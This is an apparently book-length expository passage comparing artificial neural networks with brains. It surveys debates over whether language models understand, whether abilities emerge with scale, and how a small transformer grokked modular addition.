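The inputs to a nerve cell arrive along branching fibres called dendrites. Inputs that arrive close together on one branch can strengthen each other before they reach the cell body, so the cell does more than add them up. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured this complexity by training artificial networks to predict the spikes of a detailed computer simulation of one rat cortical cell, to the millisecond, from its inputs. They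 needed a network of five to eight layers. When they removed from the simulation a type of receptor that contributes to the dendrites' non-linear responses, a network with a single layer between input and output was enough.

This result is often quoted to show how crude artificial units are, but it also shows that enough of them together can reproduce what the simulated cell does. Because the networks imitated a simulation, the result covers only the properties the researchers put into that simulation, not how the cell learns.

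In the brain, chemicals such as dopamine also affect how whole groups of cells respond and how readily their connections change. A standard artificial unit has nothing comparable, although the rewards in reinforcement learning have a loosely similar effect on what a network learns. Most nerve cells either excite or inhibit all the cells they connect to, whereas an artificial unit can excite some units and inhibit others, and training can turn a positive weight into a negative one.

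Francis Crick, who helped to discover the structure of DNA, thought that the learning rule was the least realistic part of neural networks. In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), he argued that the brain was unlikely to use backpropagation, because it would require information to travel rapidly backwards along a nerve cell's output fibre. Backpropagation also uses the weights in later layers to correct a weight in an early layer, and a nerve cell has no obvious way to receive information about the strength of connections further along.

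In *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016), Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues later removed part of this difficulty by sending the errors back through separate connections with fixed random strengths. Their networks still learned, because the forward connections gradually adapted until the random feedback became useful. A brain could therefore do something like backpropagation without copying the strengths of its forward connections into its feedback connections, but the experiment gives no evidence that any brain does.

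Training a large language model also takes far more energy and data than a person needs to learn. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or roughly 175 kilowatt-hours a year. David Patterson and colleagues estimated in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021) that training GPT-3 took 1,287,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to power a brain for more than 7,000 years. GPT-3 also trained on about 300 billion tokens, while a child has probably heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of thirteen. Hinton has made the same point about children, saying "it's not like their mother needs to say 'cow' 10,000 times".

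Neither comparison is quite fair. Millions of people can use one trained model, while every child has to learn separately. Children see and handle things as well as hearing words, and evolution has already shaped their brains. But the gap is so large that a network and a child almost certainly learn differently.

#### Failures and other resemblances

Critics of the comparison add that networks are brittle and overlook how the parts of an image fit together, as well as being wasteful with data. One classifier mistook a toy turtle for a rifle, and another network labeled a photograph of a panda a "gibbon" after researchers added noise too faint for people to notice. In a third case, a network became more confident that it was looking at a person when someone moved the mouth and an eye to the wrong places. Many image networks keep the strongest signal from each patch of a picture and discard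 its exact position, so they can still classify a jumbled face as a face.

These examples come from image classifiers of the 2010s. In later experiments, altered pictures could also mislead people who saw them only briefly. The criticism about data also needs updating, because an LLM can now learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, though only after training on far more text than anyone could read.

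A different criticism is that other statistical methods resemble the mind at least as much as neural networks do. The lasso is a way of fitting a model that penalises large weights:

quantity to minimise = prediction error + *λ* × (sum of the sizes of the weights)

Here *λ* is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Fitting tends to push a weight to zero if it reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty. The brain similarly suppresses irrelevant sensations, a process psychologists call sensory gating.

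Bagging trains many models on random resamples of the data and averages their predictions. It works for much the same reason that averaging a crowd's guesses at a county fair gave an accurate weight for an ox, as Francis Galton reported in 1907. Boosting trains models one after another, each on the errors that remain. If the target is 10 and the first model predicts 7, the second learns to predict the missing 3. Boosting resembles predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensations and uses the errors to correct itself.

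Nobody concludes from these resemblances that the lasso can think, but some people might have if researchers had named it the "gating brain". This suggests that people pay attention to the likeness between networks and brains partly because of the name.

Some researchers would prefer to drop the biological terms. O'Reilly's *Introduction to Artificial Neural Networks with Keras* mentions the proposal to say "units" instead of "neurons". It gives the engineering reason that people who think of units as neurons may limit themselves to designs a brain could use.

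Dhaliwal, Lepage-Richer and Suchman (2024) note in *Neural Networks* that one could equally well present any neural network as a series of matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) multiplying one another. Suppose two units receive the inputs 2 and 1. The first has weights 0.5 and −3, and the second has weights 1 and 2. Their weighted sums are −2 and 4, and if negative sums become zero, their outputs are 0 and 4. The same step is multiplying a matrix with rows (0.5, −3) and (1, 2) by the list (2, 1) and replacing negative results with zero. Dhaliwal and colleagues argue that the picture of connected nerve cells prevailed through sustained efforts to make a particular idea of intelligence look natural.

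### Networks that predict brain activity

A network and a brain could be similar at a larger scale even though their individual units and cells differ. Researchers look for such similarities by showing the same pictures or sentences to a network and to a person or animal. They then find the weighted combination of the network's internal numbers that best matches the recorded brain activity, and test whether it also predicts the brain's response to pictures or sentences they had set aside.

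The brain's response to the same picture varies from one showing to the next, and no model can predict this noise. Researchers therefore usually report the share of the explainable variation that a model predicts. If noise makes up 40% of the variation in a cell's responses and a model predicts 30% of the total, the model has predicted half of the explainable variation.

Daniel Yamins, Ha Hong and colleagues used this kind of measure in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). They optimised a network to recognise objects, without using brain recordings. Its top layer then predicted nearly half of the explainable variation in neural responses in an area of the monkey brain that responds to objects. Networks that recognised objects better tended to predict neural responses better.

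Martin Schrimpf and colleagues found something similar for text. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), they compared 43 language models with brain recordings from people reading or listening. The best models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some datasets, and models that were better at predicting the next word generally matched the recordings better.

These scores are impressive, but a network can predict brain activity for uninteresting reasons. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed three of the datasets. Earlier studies had often chosen test items at random, so many came from the same passages as the items used for fitting. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble each other whatever the person is reading. When test items were chosen this way, a simple measure of closeness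 in time predicted brain activity better than the language models did.

When training and test data were separated more strictly, sentence length, position in the passage and a fixed list of numbers for each word explained most of the brain activity that a trained model predicted in the main dataset. Only a small part depended on how words combine. A high prediction score therefore doesn't show that a model and a brain process sentences alike.

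*From Language to Cognition* (2025), by Badr AlKhamissi, Greta Tuckute and colleagues, examined models of eight sizes at 34 points during training. The models' match with the brain's language areas improved along with their grasp of linguistic rules. It was less closely tied to their world knowledge and reasoning, which kept developing later in training. If that is right, a brain score measures something real about language but is a poor guide to world knowledge and reasoning, the abilities most in dispute.

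The strongest warning comes from research on grid cells, nerve cells that help animals keep track of where they are. Each fires when the animal reaches any of a set of regularly spaced places. Several groups had trained networks to work out position from movement and reported that units like grid cells appeared. This suggested that learning the task naturally produces the brain's solution.

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete tested this suggestion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022) by training more than 11,000 networks. Very few developed grid-like activity unless they were given very specific constraints that biological systems don't have. Schaeffer told Trafton, in *Study Urges Caution When Comparing Neural Networks To the Brain*, that researchers had needed to "bake in those results". Khona was more hopeful and said that the right constraints can lead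 a model to a brain-like solution.

Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had published some of the earlier findings, disputed this in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (2022). They argued that their theory had already predicted which choices would produce grid cells. But both groups accept that learning the task isn't enough to produce them. So when a network resembles the brain, the resemblance could come from training or from the researchers' choices.

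### Two inferences from the name

Someone who hears the term "neural network" may reason as follows:

1. Brains are neural networks, and they can think.
2. This program is a neural network.
3. Therefore, this program can think.

The conclusion wouldn't follow even if "neural network" meant the same thing in both premises. A spinal cord consists of real nerve cells, but nobody thinks it can understand a conversation. A language model is already a neural network before training, when it produces gibberish. The argument also needs the premise that the program shares whatever enables brains to think. High brain scores could support that premise only if they measured that shared feature.

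The opposite inference is that artificial networks can't think because they have no spikes, dendrites or dopamine. This follows only if thinking requires those features. O'Reilly compares networks to aeroplanes, which were inspired by birds but don't flap their wings. The comparison shows that one can sometimes copy an ability without copying the mechanism. But functionalists and their critics disagree about whether this is true of thinking, whereas everyone agrees that it is true of flying.

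In McCulloch and Pitts's main model, one active inhibitory input stops a cell from firing. In their alternative version, it only increases the number of other inputs the cell needs to fire. They proved that any net of either kind has a counterpart of the other kind that gives the same results, though perhaps not at the same time. Two nervous systems could therefore have different cells and still compute the same things.

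Some differences may well matter. An LLM's weights normally stay fixed while people use it, whereas a brain keeps changing. People who think cognition includes lasting learning from experience have reason to count this against the model, and can test it by telling the model something new and asking about it in a separate conversation. It is harder to say what a system loses by lacking dopamine, since another mechanism might have the same effect on what it learns. Searle would reply that the biology itself matters, rather than its effects, but he would need to support that with more than a list of differences.

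The grid-cell study also provides evidence that not every difference from the brain is a defect. Many of the networks that developed no grid-like activity still learned to keep track of their position, so the brain's method isn't the only one that works for that task.

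## Views between the two: partial, different or borrowed understanding

If a network can keep track of its position by a method that brains don't use, perhaps it can also understand things in a way that people don't. Mitchell and Krakauer (2023) take this possibility seriously in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*. Other writers think models understand only partly, or only pass on what people have understood.

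### Kinds and degrees of understanding

Mitchell and Krakauer say that people understand the world through concepts, which are mental models of things, situations and their causes. Good concepts are simple and need little data. Ptolemy predicted the positions of the planets with circles moving on circles, Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by gravity.

Language models learn an enormous number of correlations between tokens, which can be mistaken for concepts until the test questions change. BERT, an earlier model, nearly matched people on a test that asked which of two statements was consistent with an argument. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" in the statements helped to predict the answers. When they removed this clue, BERT did little better than guessing.

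Mitchell and Krakauer allow that relying on correlations can sometimes work best. AlphaFold predicts the structures of proteins better than any person could, and they suggest that such ability might count as a new form of understanding. They expect statistical models to do best where there is vast recorded knowledge, and people to do best where data are scarce but causes are clear. Mitchell still thinks the difference between people and these models is large. She told WBUR's *Brainwaves* that people predict words too, but that there is "a lot more going on in our brains".

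They also consider a version of the grounding problem, in which a model trained on text can't connect "tickle" with the sensation, so saying that it understands may be a category error. Someone unpersuaded by that example could still ask why both modes count as *understanding*. If they count because they predict accurately, then so do Ptolemy's circles and LOOK-UP, the table of times and distances for falling objects.

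Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, offers a stricter answer. A system understands a property of some target if it meets four conditions:

1. Part of the system is an adequate model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without merely memorising it.
3. Stable rules connect the model to the target, such as the rule that turns a photograph into numbers.
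4. The system can use the model to work out the property, at least approximately.

To separate tracking from memorising, Freeborn borrows an idea from Daniel Dennett. A pattern in some data is real if a description of it is shorter than a list of the data and predicts better than chance. The first part of this can be written as:

*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*) < *L*(*D*)

Here *L*(*D*) is the length of a plain list of the data, *L*(*H*) is the length of a hypothesis, and *L*(*D* | *H*) is the length of the corrections needed to recover the data from the hypothesis. Suppose a list of 1,000 measured distances takes 20 bits per distance, or 20,000 bits in all. A formula that takes 500 bits to state and leaves a 5-bit correction for each distance reduces the total to 5,500 bits, while LOOK-UP saves nothing because it is the list itself.

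A learner can also compress the wrong thing, for example by recognising cows from the grass behind them. Freeborn therefore asks whether predictions stay accurate when irrelevant features change, such as the background of a photograph. The more a system compresses and the more such changes it can handle, the more it understands.

He illustrates this with two networks trained on some of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One fitted curves to the planet's changing position in the sky. It captured real regularities, such as the loops in which Mars seems to move backwards, but it contained no orbit. The other was built to describe Mars as moving round the Sun in an ellipse, so training only had to find the ellipse's measurements. Its estimate of the eccentricity, which measures how far an ellipse departs from a circle, was 0.096, close to the modern value of 0.093. Freeborn credits the second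 network with more understanding than the first. But he had supplied Kepler's central idea himself, and he accepts that one can question how much credit the network deserves.

Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often understand, but that their understanding is usually "fractured". The scientific ideal is a few explicit principles that cover many cases, as Newton's laws cover both cannonballs and planets. Networks more often end up with a patchwork of local rules. Gradient descent finds such rules more easily, and once the error is low, training does little to push the weights towards anything more general. This could explain why the same system succeeds at a hard problem and fails at an easy one.

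Critics can object that Freeborn's standard for understanding is too low, since it requires neither a grasp of causes nor any experience. He describes his account as deliberately thin and points out that much human understanding wouldn't meet the scientific ideal either. A physicist who catches a ball, for example, doesn't calculate its path.

Freeborn leaves LLMs for later work, but Lin addresses them. He claims that they have functional understanding in limited domains because they can generalise, learn from examples in a prompt and reason in several steps. They lack a body, lasting learning from use and a stable internal state, so he separates competence at tasks from agency, which involves beliefs and intentions. He criticises publishers for stating in their policies that LLMs can't replicate "human creative and critical thinking", because this treats such thinking as all or nothing.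 He would ask which tasks a system performs reliably. That question is more useful to a publisher, but Dr Decode would say that it doesn't answer hers, which was how each program reached its answers.

### Language and thought

Freeborn suggests asking first whether LLMs understand language, and then whether this gives them any understanding of the world. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction between formal and functional competence in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*. Formal competence is knowledge of a language's rules and patterns, such as knowing that "the keys to the old, wooden kitchen cabinet" takes "are", not "is". Functional competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also requires reasoning, general knowledge, keeping track of a situation and working out what other people think.

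Their main reason for separating language from thought is that the human brain separates them. Its language areas respond when people read or listen, but not when they do arithmetic or follow a computer program. People with global aphasia have lost almost all their language, yet some can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. In semantic dementia, people can still speak but may no longer know that pumpkins are orange, even when they see pictures.

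It is therefore a mistake to infer that a system is good at thought because it is good at language, or bad at language because it is bad at thought. Mahowald and colleagues judged that LLMs had nearly human formal competence in English but patchy functional competence. For instance, models could handle the form of "the better the syntax, the better the semantics", but when told that the syntax was better, they had trouble inferring that the semantics was too. GPT-3 could add two-digit numbers but was unreliable with three-digit ones.

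Models now do much harder mathematics than that, but developers have since added training on checked answers and access to tools. The progress therefore doesn't refute Mahowald and colleagues, who thought that functional competence would probably take more than predicting words. They also accepted that text alone could in principle teach a model much of what it needs, because people put so much of their knowledge into words.

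Recent studies still find that smaller models learn the form of language first. *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (2026) followed an open model, OLMo 2, through its training. The model scored above 80% on a grammar test within 25 billion tokens. It needed at least 300 billion to score consistently above chance on false-belief tasks, which ask, for example, where someone will look for an object that was moved while they were away. *Unpacking Let Alone* (2025) reports that models trained on roughly as much language as a person encounters learned where "let alone" belongs in a sentence but not what it means. They could not tell that "he can't boil an egg, let alone cook dinner" implies that cooking dinner is harder.

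The gap between grammatical and functional ability can be small. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), a model with 1.4 billion weights scored 0.824 on grammar and 0.757 on a mixture of functional tests. The tests differ in difficulty, so the difference between the scores is only a rough measure of the gap. Results from small models also don't show how large the gap is in the leading systems.

*Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) examined how well a model predicted activity in each half of the brain. A difference between the halves appeared around when the model began to write well-formed prose during training, and it did not track the model's scores in mathematics or reasoning. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models with the brain's language areas.

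The step from brains to machines is the weaker part of the case. Mahowald and colleagues expect that models will need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for language and thought, whether engineers build them in or training produces them. They admit that a system without this division could in theory behave the same way. *Large Language Models* (2023) describes the distinction as useful whether or not one accepts the argument from neuroscience. It helps to show whether a failure lies in language or in thought. But someone can accept that a system has functional competence in physics and still question whether that amounts to understanding.

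### Knowledge from other people

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that people should stop thinking of large models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models to print, libraries and markets, which let people use what others know. A market price, for example, condenses a lot of information, and a buyer can act on it without knowing how the product was made. Similarly, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application draws on the work of thousands of earlier applicants.

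The argument depends on the difference between passing on knowledge and producing it, which matters particularly to Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn. People act on a changing world, form new ideas about it and revise them as evidence comes in. Without their discoveries, there would be nothing to pass on. Farrell and colleagues hold that large models have no conception of truth and falsity, and that making them bigger won't turn them into agents. They grant that an artificial system could in principle discover truths for itself, since brains do. Farrell and Shalizi returned to the theme in *AI as Social Technology* (2026).

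New mathematical results are hard to explain on this view. Lin describes AlphaEvolve, a search system guided by a language model, which improved on the best-known solutions to several of 67 mathematical problems. It can't have been passing on those improvements from people, because nobody had found them yet. Farrell and colleagues could reply that people chose the problems and set the criteria for scoring each attempt, and Lin agrees that the novelty doesn't come from the model alone. But a person who solves a problem that a colleague set and checked has still discovered something, not just passed on what others knew. The reply is weaker still for models that train on their own successful attempts, since their weights may come to contain methods that no person wrote down.

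A system that only passes on knowledge might still understand it. A physics teacher who has never discovered anything can understand physics, while a library catalogue helps people find physics books without understanding anything. Knowing that a model is a cultural technology doesn't tell us whether it is more like the teacher or the catalogue.

### Useful descriptions and played parts

Farrell and colleagues call chatbots the successors to Hercules and Peter Rabbit, because stories have always used invented characters to convey information. Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds had developed a related idea in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They treat a chatbot as playing a character, usually a helpful assistant. Users can then talk about what the character knows and wants without implying that the model has human beliefs or wishes.

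Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot may announce that it has thought of an object when it has not settled on one. If the user asks for the answer and then has the program generate that reply again, it may name a different object that fits all the earlier answers just as well. (A model that writes out intermediate working could avoid this by naming an object there first.)

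Role play explains apparent wishes and feelings better than it explains cognition. An actor can play a grieving widow without grieving, but an actor who plays a chess champion and beats everyone in the room is good at chess. Likewise, a model that plays a programmer and writes working software has real programming skill.

Dennett would put less weight on what lies behind the character. For him, a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behavior by taking the intentional stance, so there is no further fact about whether the beliefs are "really" there. The usual objection is that this attributes minds to too many things. Saying that a thermostat "believes" the room is cold predicts what it will do, but adds little, because a description of the switch is just as short and predicts just as well. Nobody has an equally short and predictive alternative for an LLM. The intentional stance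 can still mispredict an LLM in twenty questions, where a player who had chosen an object would name the same one every time and an LLM may not.

### One problem about orbits

These views lead to different judgements of the same answer. Suppose someone asks a language model how a satellite's orbital period changes if it moves to a circular orbit four times as far from the planet's centre. By Kepler's third law, the period is proportional to the distance raised to the power 3/2, so it becomes 4<sup>3/2</sup> = 8 times as long. The model gives this answer and explains it clearly.

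The user then asks about an imaginary universe in which gravity weakens with the cube of the distance instead of the square. There, a satellite's speed in a circular orbit is inversely proportional to its distance. At four times the distance, it has four times as far to travel at a quarter of the speed, so the orbit takes 16 times as long. Suppose the model's output is eight again, with an explanation just as clear as before.

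Lin could still credit the model with functional understanding of ordinary orbit problems if it solves them reliably. Freeborn could say that it grasps something real about orbits but not the law behind them, which was roughly Kepler's position before Newton. Mahowald and colleagues would see the second explanation as formal competence without the reasoning it needed. Shanahan would caution that a model can play a confused student as easily as a tutor, so a wrong answer in one role doesn't show what it could do in another.

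If the model's answer is 16, most of these verdicts become more favorable. Mitchell and Krakauer would still want to know whether it used a causal model or a correlation, because physics textbooks also discuss other laws of gravity. Dennett would ask only whether "it knows how orbits depend on gravity" keeps predicting its answers to new variations. If so, he would count the description as true without needing to look inside the model.

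Farrell and colleagues have no reason to change their verdict in either case, because Newton made the discovery whether the model passed on his method well or badly. Their verdict is about where the knowledge came from, but the user wanted to know whether to trust the model with the next problem.

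## Whether abilities emerge with scale or only seem to

When a language model fails the problem about orbits, a larger successor may solve it. Researchers have reported many such changes, and some say the ability "emerged" as the models grew. The word has other senses too, and evidence for emergence in one sense may not be evidence for it in another.

AI researchers usually follow *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it. The paper adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extrapolating from the small models.

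Philosophers use "emergence" for a relation between a whole and its parts. Mark Bedau calls a property weakly emergent if it follows from the parts and their rules, but running the system is the only way to discover it. His best-known example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. The rules determine everything that happens, but for many starting patterns the only way to find out whether the cells will die out is to run the game. Nobody could derive a strongly emergent property from the parts, even in principle. David Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence.

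The claim that cognition can emerge from training fits weak emergence better than strong emergence. Engineers know how gradient descent changes the weights, but they generally have to run it to find out what the network will learn. The claim doesn't require strong emergence, at least for functionalists, because they see no reason why cognition should be ruled out by the fact that every output of a network follows from its weights and input by arithmetic.

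The claim that cognition can emerge from training doesn't require a sudden jump in ability. An ability can be real even if it develops gradually, as reading does in children. A jump wouldn't prove the claim either, because a model that memorised the answers to a test could also improve suddenly. But jumps have attracted attention because they suggest that a larger network is doing something new rather than just doing the same thing better.

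### Jumps in test scores

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of examples. On a set of short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion weights scored close to zero, as did versions of Google's LaMDA with fewer than 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did much better. The list also includes Patel and Pavlick's test of colours and directions, on which only the largest version of GPT-3 beat chance.

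One of their examples shows that when one network fails at a task, others may still be able to learn it. A test called Word in Context asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the model's design or its training objective might be the reason. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design but was larger, with 540 billion weights, later beat chance without the changes they had proposed.

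Rylan Schaeffer, who had also led the study of grid cells, suspected that many of these jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, explained how a steady improvement could look sudden. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and a model gets each one right with probability *p*. If the tokens are independent, the probability that the whole answer is right is *p*<sup>10</sup>:

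| Probability that each token is right | Probability that all ten are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

A researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers sees the score rise from 0.11 to 0.90, although the model started out getting four out of five tokens right. A weaker model with *p* = 0.5 would answer only about one question in 1,000 perfectly. On a 100-question test, it would have a 91% chance of scoring zero, so it would seem to lack the ability.

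Tokens aren't independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge, but the same reasoning can explain much of the jump in real scores. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports scores on three-digit addition of 1% with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If each answer has three digits, and each digit is independently right with the same probability, that probability would have to be about 0.22, 0.43 and 0.93 for the three models. It rises by about 0.19 per doubling in size between the first two models and 0.13 between the last two, so accuracy per digit improved no faster during the supposed jump than before it.

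Multiple-choice tests can produce a jump in another way. If a question has two options and a model's probability for the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from zero to one.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on four models from the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens would have to change to correct it, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more of them exactly right than chance would predict. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, one for exact answers and one for multiple choice. The researchers also created an apparent jump in a family of image classifiers that had improved gradually,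 and for which nobody had reported a jump, by giving credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, having found that on six BIG-Bench tasks the loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. Jason Wei answered the fuller objection in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He argued that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38 and has no use for a nearly right answer. This is a good reason to care about exact answers, but it doesn't show that the network began to work differently when its answers became exact.

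His other replies bear more directly on that question. He argued that a smooth measure should help researchers predict when a jump will come, and said he had seen no substantial evidence that it could. He also pointed out that the loss itself doesn't always improve smoothly. It had a large kink on a task of converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some emergent abilities may be real, and claim only that some reported ones are mirages.

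### Thresholds in loss

One way to avoid the scoring problem is to look for thresholds in measures that change smoothly. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion weights on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They compared the models by pretraining loss instead of size. Models with the same loss scored about the same on 12 tests, whether they had reached that loss by being larger or by training on more text.

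On eight of the tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exams and mathematical word problems in the two languages, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the two exams, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability that the models gave to the right option. This measure can change smoothly, but it began to rise at the same threshold.

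They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. This score did improve before the threshold, but only because the models became less overconfident, without learning any answers. On a question with four options, a model that puts all its probability on an option picked at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. If it gives every option 0.25 instead, its score is 0.75. Schaeffer and colleagues had relied on the Brier score to show that LaMDA's jumps disappeared, so this is a reason to check what their smooth curves measured.

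Past the thresholds that Du and colleagues found, at a loss of 2.2, scores rose gradually rather than jumping. These thresholds do not correspond to a particular model size. A LLaMA model with 13 billion weights, trained on more and better-filtered text, did better on MMLU than GPT-3 with 175 billion. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this study, because loss depends on the text and on how developers divide it into tokens.

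The study gives some support to Sutskever's argument that better prediction requires understanding, because the models that predicted text better also scored higher on exams. But it doesn't show how the models arrived at their answers.

Some reported abilities may be less new than they look. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Sheng Lu and colleagues, who concluded that such abilities come from memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is the use of examples in the prompt. If so, a large model that can suddenly unscramble words may only have become better at following examples. This would not settle whether abilities emerge, because the model also had to acquire in-context learning during training.

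Two studies suggest that not every jump is a product of scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared networks trained on addition from different random starting points. The results fell into two groups even on a continuous measure, the largest loss on any token of the answer. Here, a gradual rise in average performance could mean that more networks are learning the task, not that each one is slowly improving. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including the range of words in a model's output, changed abruptly at the same point in training.

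The dispute continued in 2026. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) found results consistent with a sudden transition, but tested too narrow a range of models to be conclusive. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump persists when the scoring rule, test questions or prompt change, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it. Finding a mechanism is the hardest of these checks, and the clearest example comes from a very small network.

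### A network that learned to add on a circle

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of simple operations. Some networks memorised their training examples but kept failing on new ones, then long afterwards began to get the new ones right. The researchers called this "grokking", from a science-fiction word for understanding something deeply.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, investigated what happens inside such a network. They used addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which is 13 past a full turn, so the answer is 13. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums.

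The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the new sums rose to nearly 100%. The scoring rule can't explain this jump, because the loss on the new sums also fell suddenly.

#### The procedure

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the network's weights how it was adding. It turns each number into an angle, like a position on a clock face with 113 hours. Each hour takes up 360/113, or about 3.19 degrees, so 55 is at 175.2 degrees and 71 is at 226.2. These add up to 401.4 degrees, or 41.4 after subtracting a full turn, which is the position of 13.

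The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores their sines and cosines, and combines them using two rules from school trigonometry. If *w* is the angle for one hour, then:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

It then gives every possible answer *c* a score using a third rule:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

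The right answer gets the highest score because the cosine of zero is 1, the highest value a cosine can have. But on a single clock face, neighbouring answers score almost as high. For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, scores 1 and 14 scores 0.998.

The network avoids this problem by using five faces, on which each step from one number to the next covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 hours instead of one. The right answer scores 1 on every face, for a total of 5 if the faces count equally. The wrong answer 14 scores 0.71 on the first face but is negative on the other four, for a total of about −2.0. Numbers that are close together on one face are far apart on another, so only the right answer scores high on all five.

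The researchers checked this by changing the network's output. The loss rose considerably when they removed any one of the five components, but fell by 70% when they kept only those five, so the rest had been making the output slightly worse.

#### The three phases

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the network's finished procedure, they could look for it earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training sums and did not use the five components.

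Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the loss hardly changed on either the training sums or the new ones. But the later in this period the researchers removed the five components from the output, the worse the network did on sums it had already memorised. It was coming to rely on trigonometry for answers it had previously got from memory.

Between passes 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost most of what it had memorised, and it started getting new sums right only after that. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised solution had been adding noise to the answers from the trigonometric procedure. The network had already formed this general method, and its accuracy on new sums jumped when the noise went away.

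Memorising the training sums had already brought the loss close to zero, so the sums alone did little to change the network further. The change was driven by weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Weights stay large only if they reduce the loss enough, and the trigonometric procedure needs less total weight than a memorised list. Without weight decay or something similar, these networks never grokked.

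*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a prediction that supports this account. If the two solutions compete on efficiency, a network that has learned the general method should go back to memorising when there are few enough examples to memorise efficiently. Vikrant Varma and colleagues found that this happens and called it "ungrokking".

The long delay isn't essential. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the delay with images, language and molecules, and removed it from the kind of task where others first saw it. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough data, accuracy on the training sums and on new ones rose together. Networks also don't all learn exactly the same method. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes two, which researchers call the "Clock" and the "Pizza".

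#### Whether it understands addition

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change as one from rote memorisation to principled understanding, and there is a good case for this. The network began as something like LOOK-UP and ended as something like EQUATION, and here the designers hadn't supplied the formula or even told the network that the inputs were numbers. Each input was a separate symbol with no built-in order, so the network had to learn from the sums how the symbols were arranged.

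However, its understanding is very narrow. It can't count or subtract, and nothing connects its symbols to quantities of anything. It can't even learn from the sums which symbol means "one", because every sum in the table stays correct if all the numbers are doubled modulo 113. For example, 55 + 71 = 13 becomes 110 + 29 = 26. As with the compass directions, the network has learned a structure without learning what it applies to.

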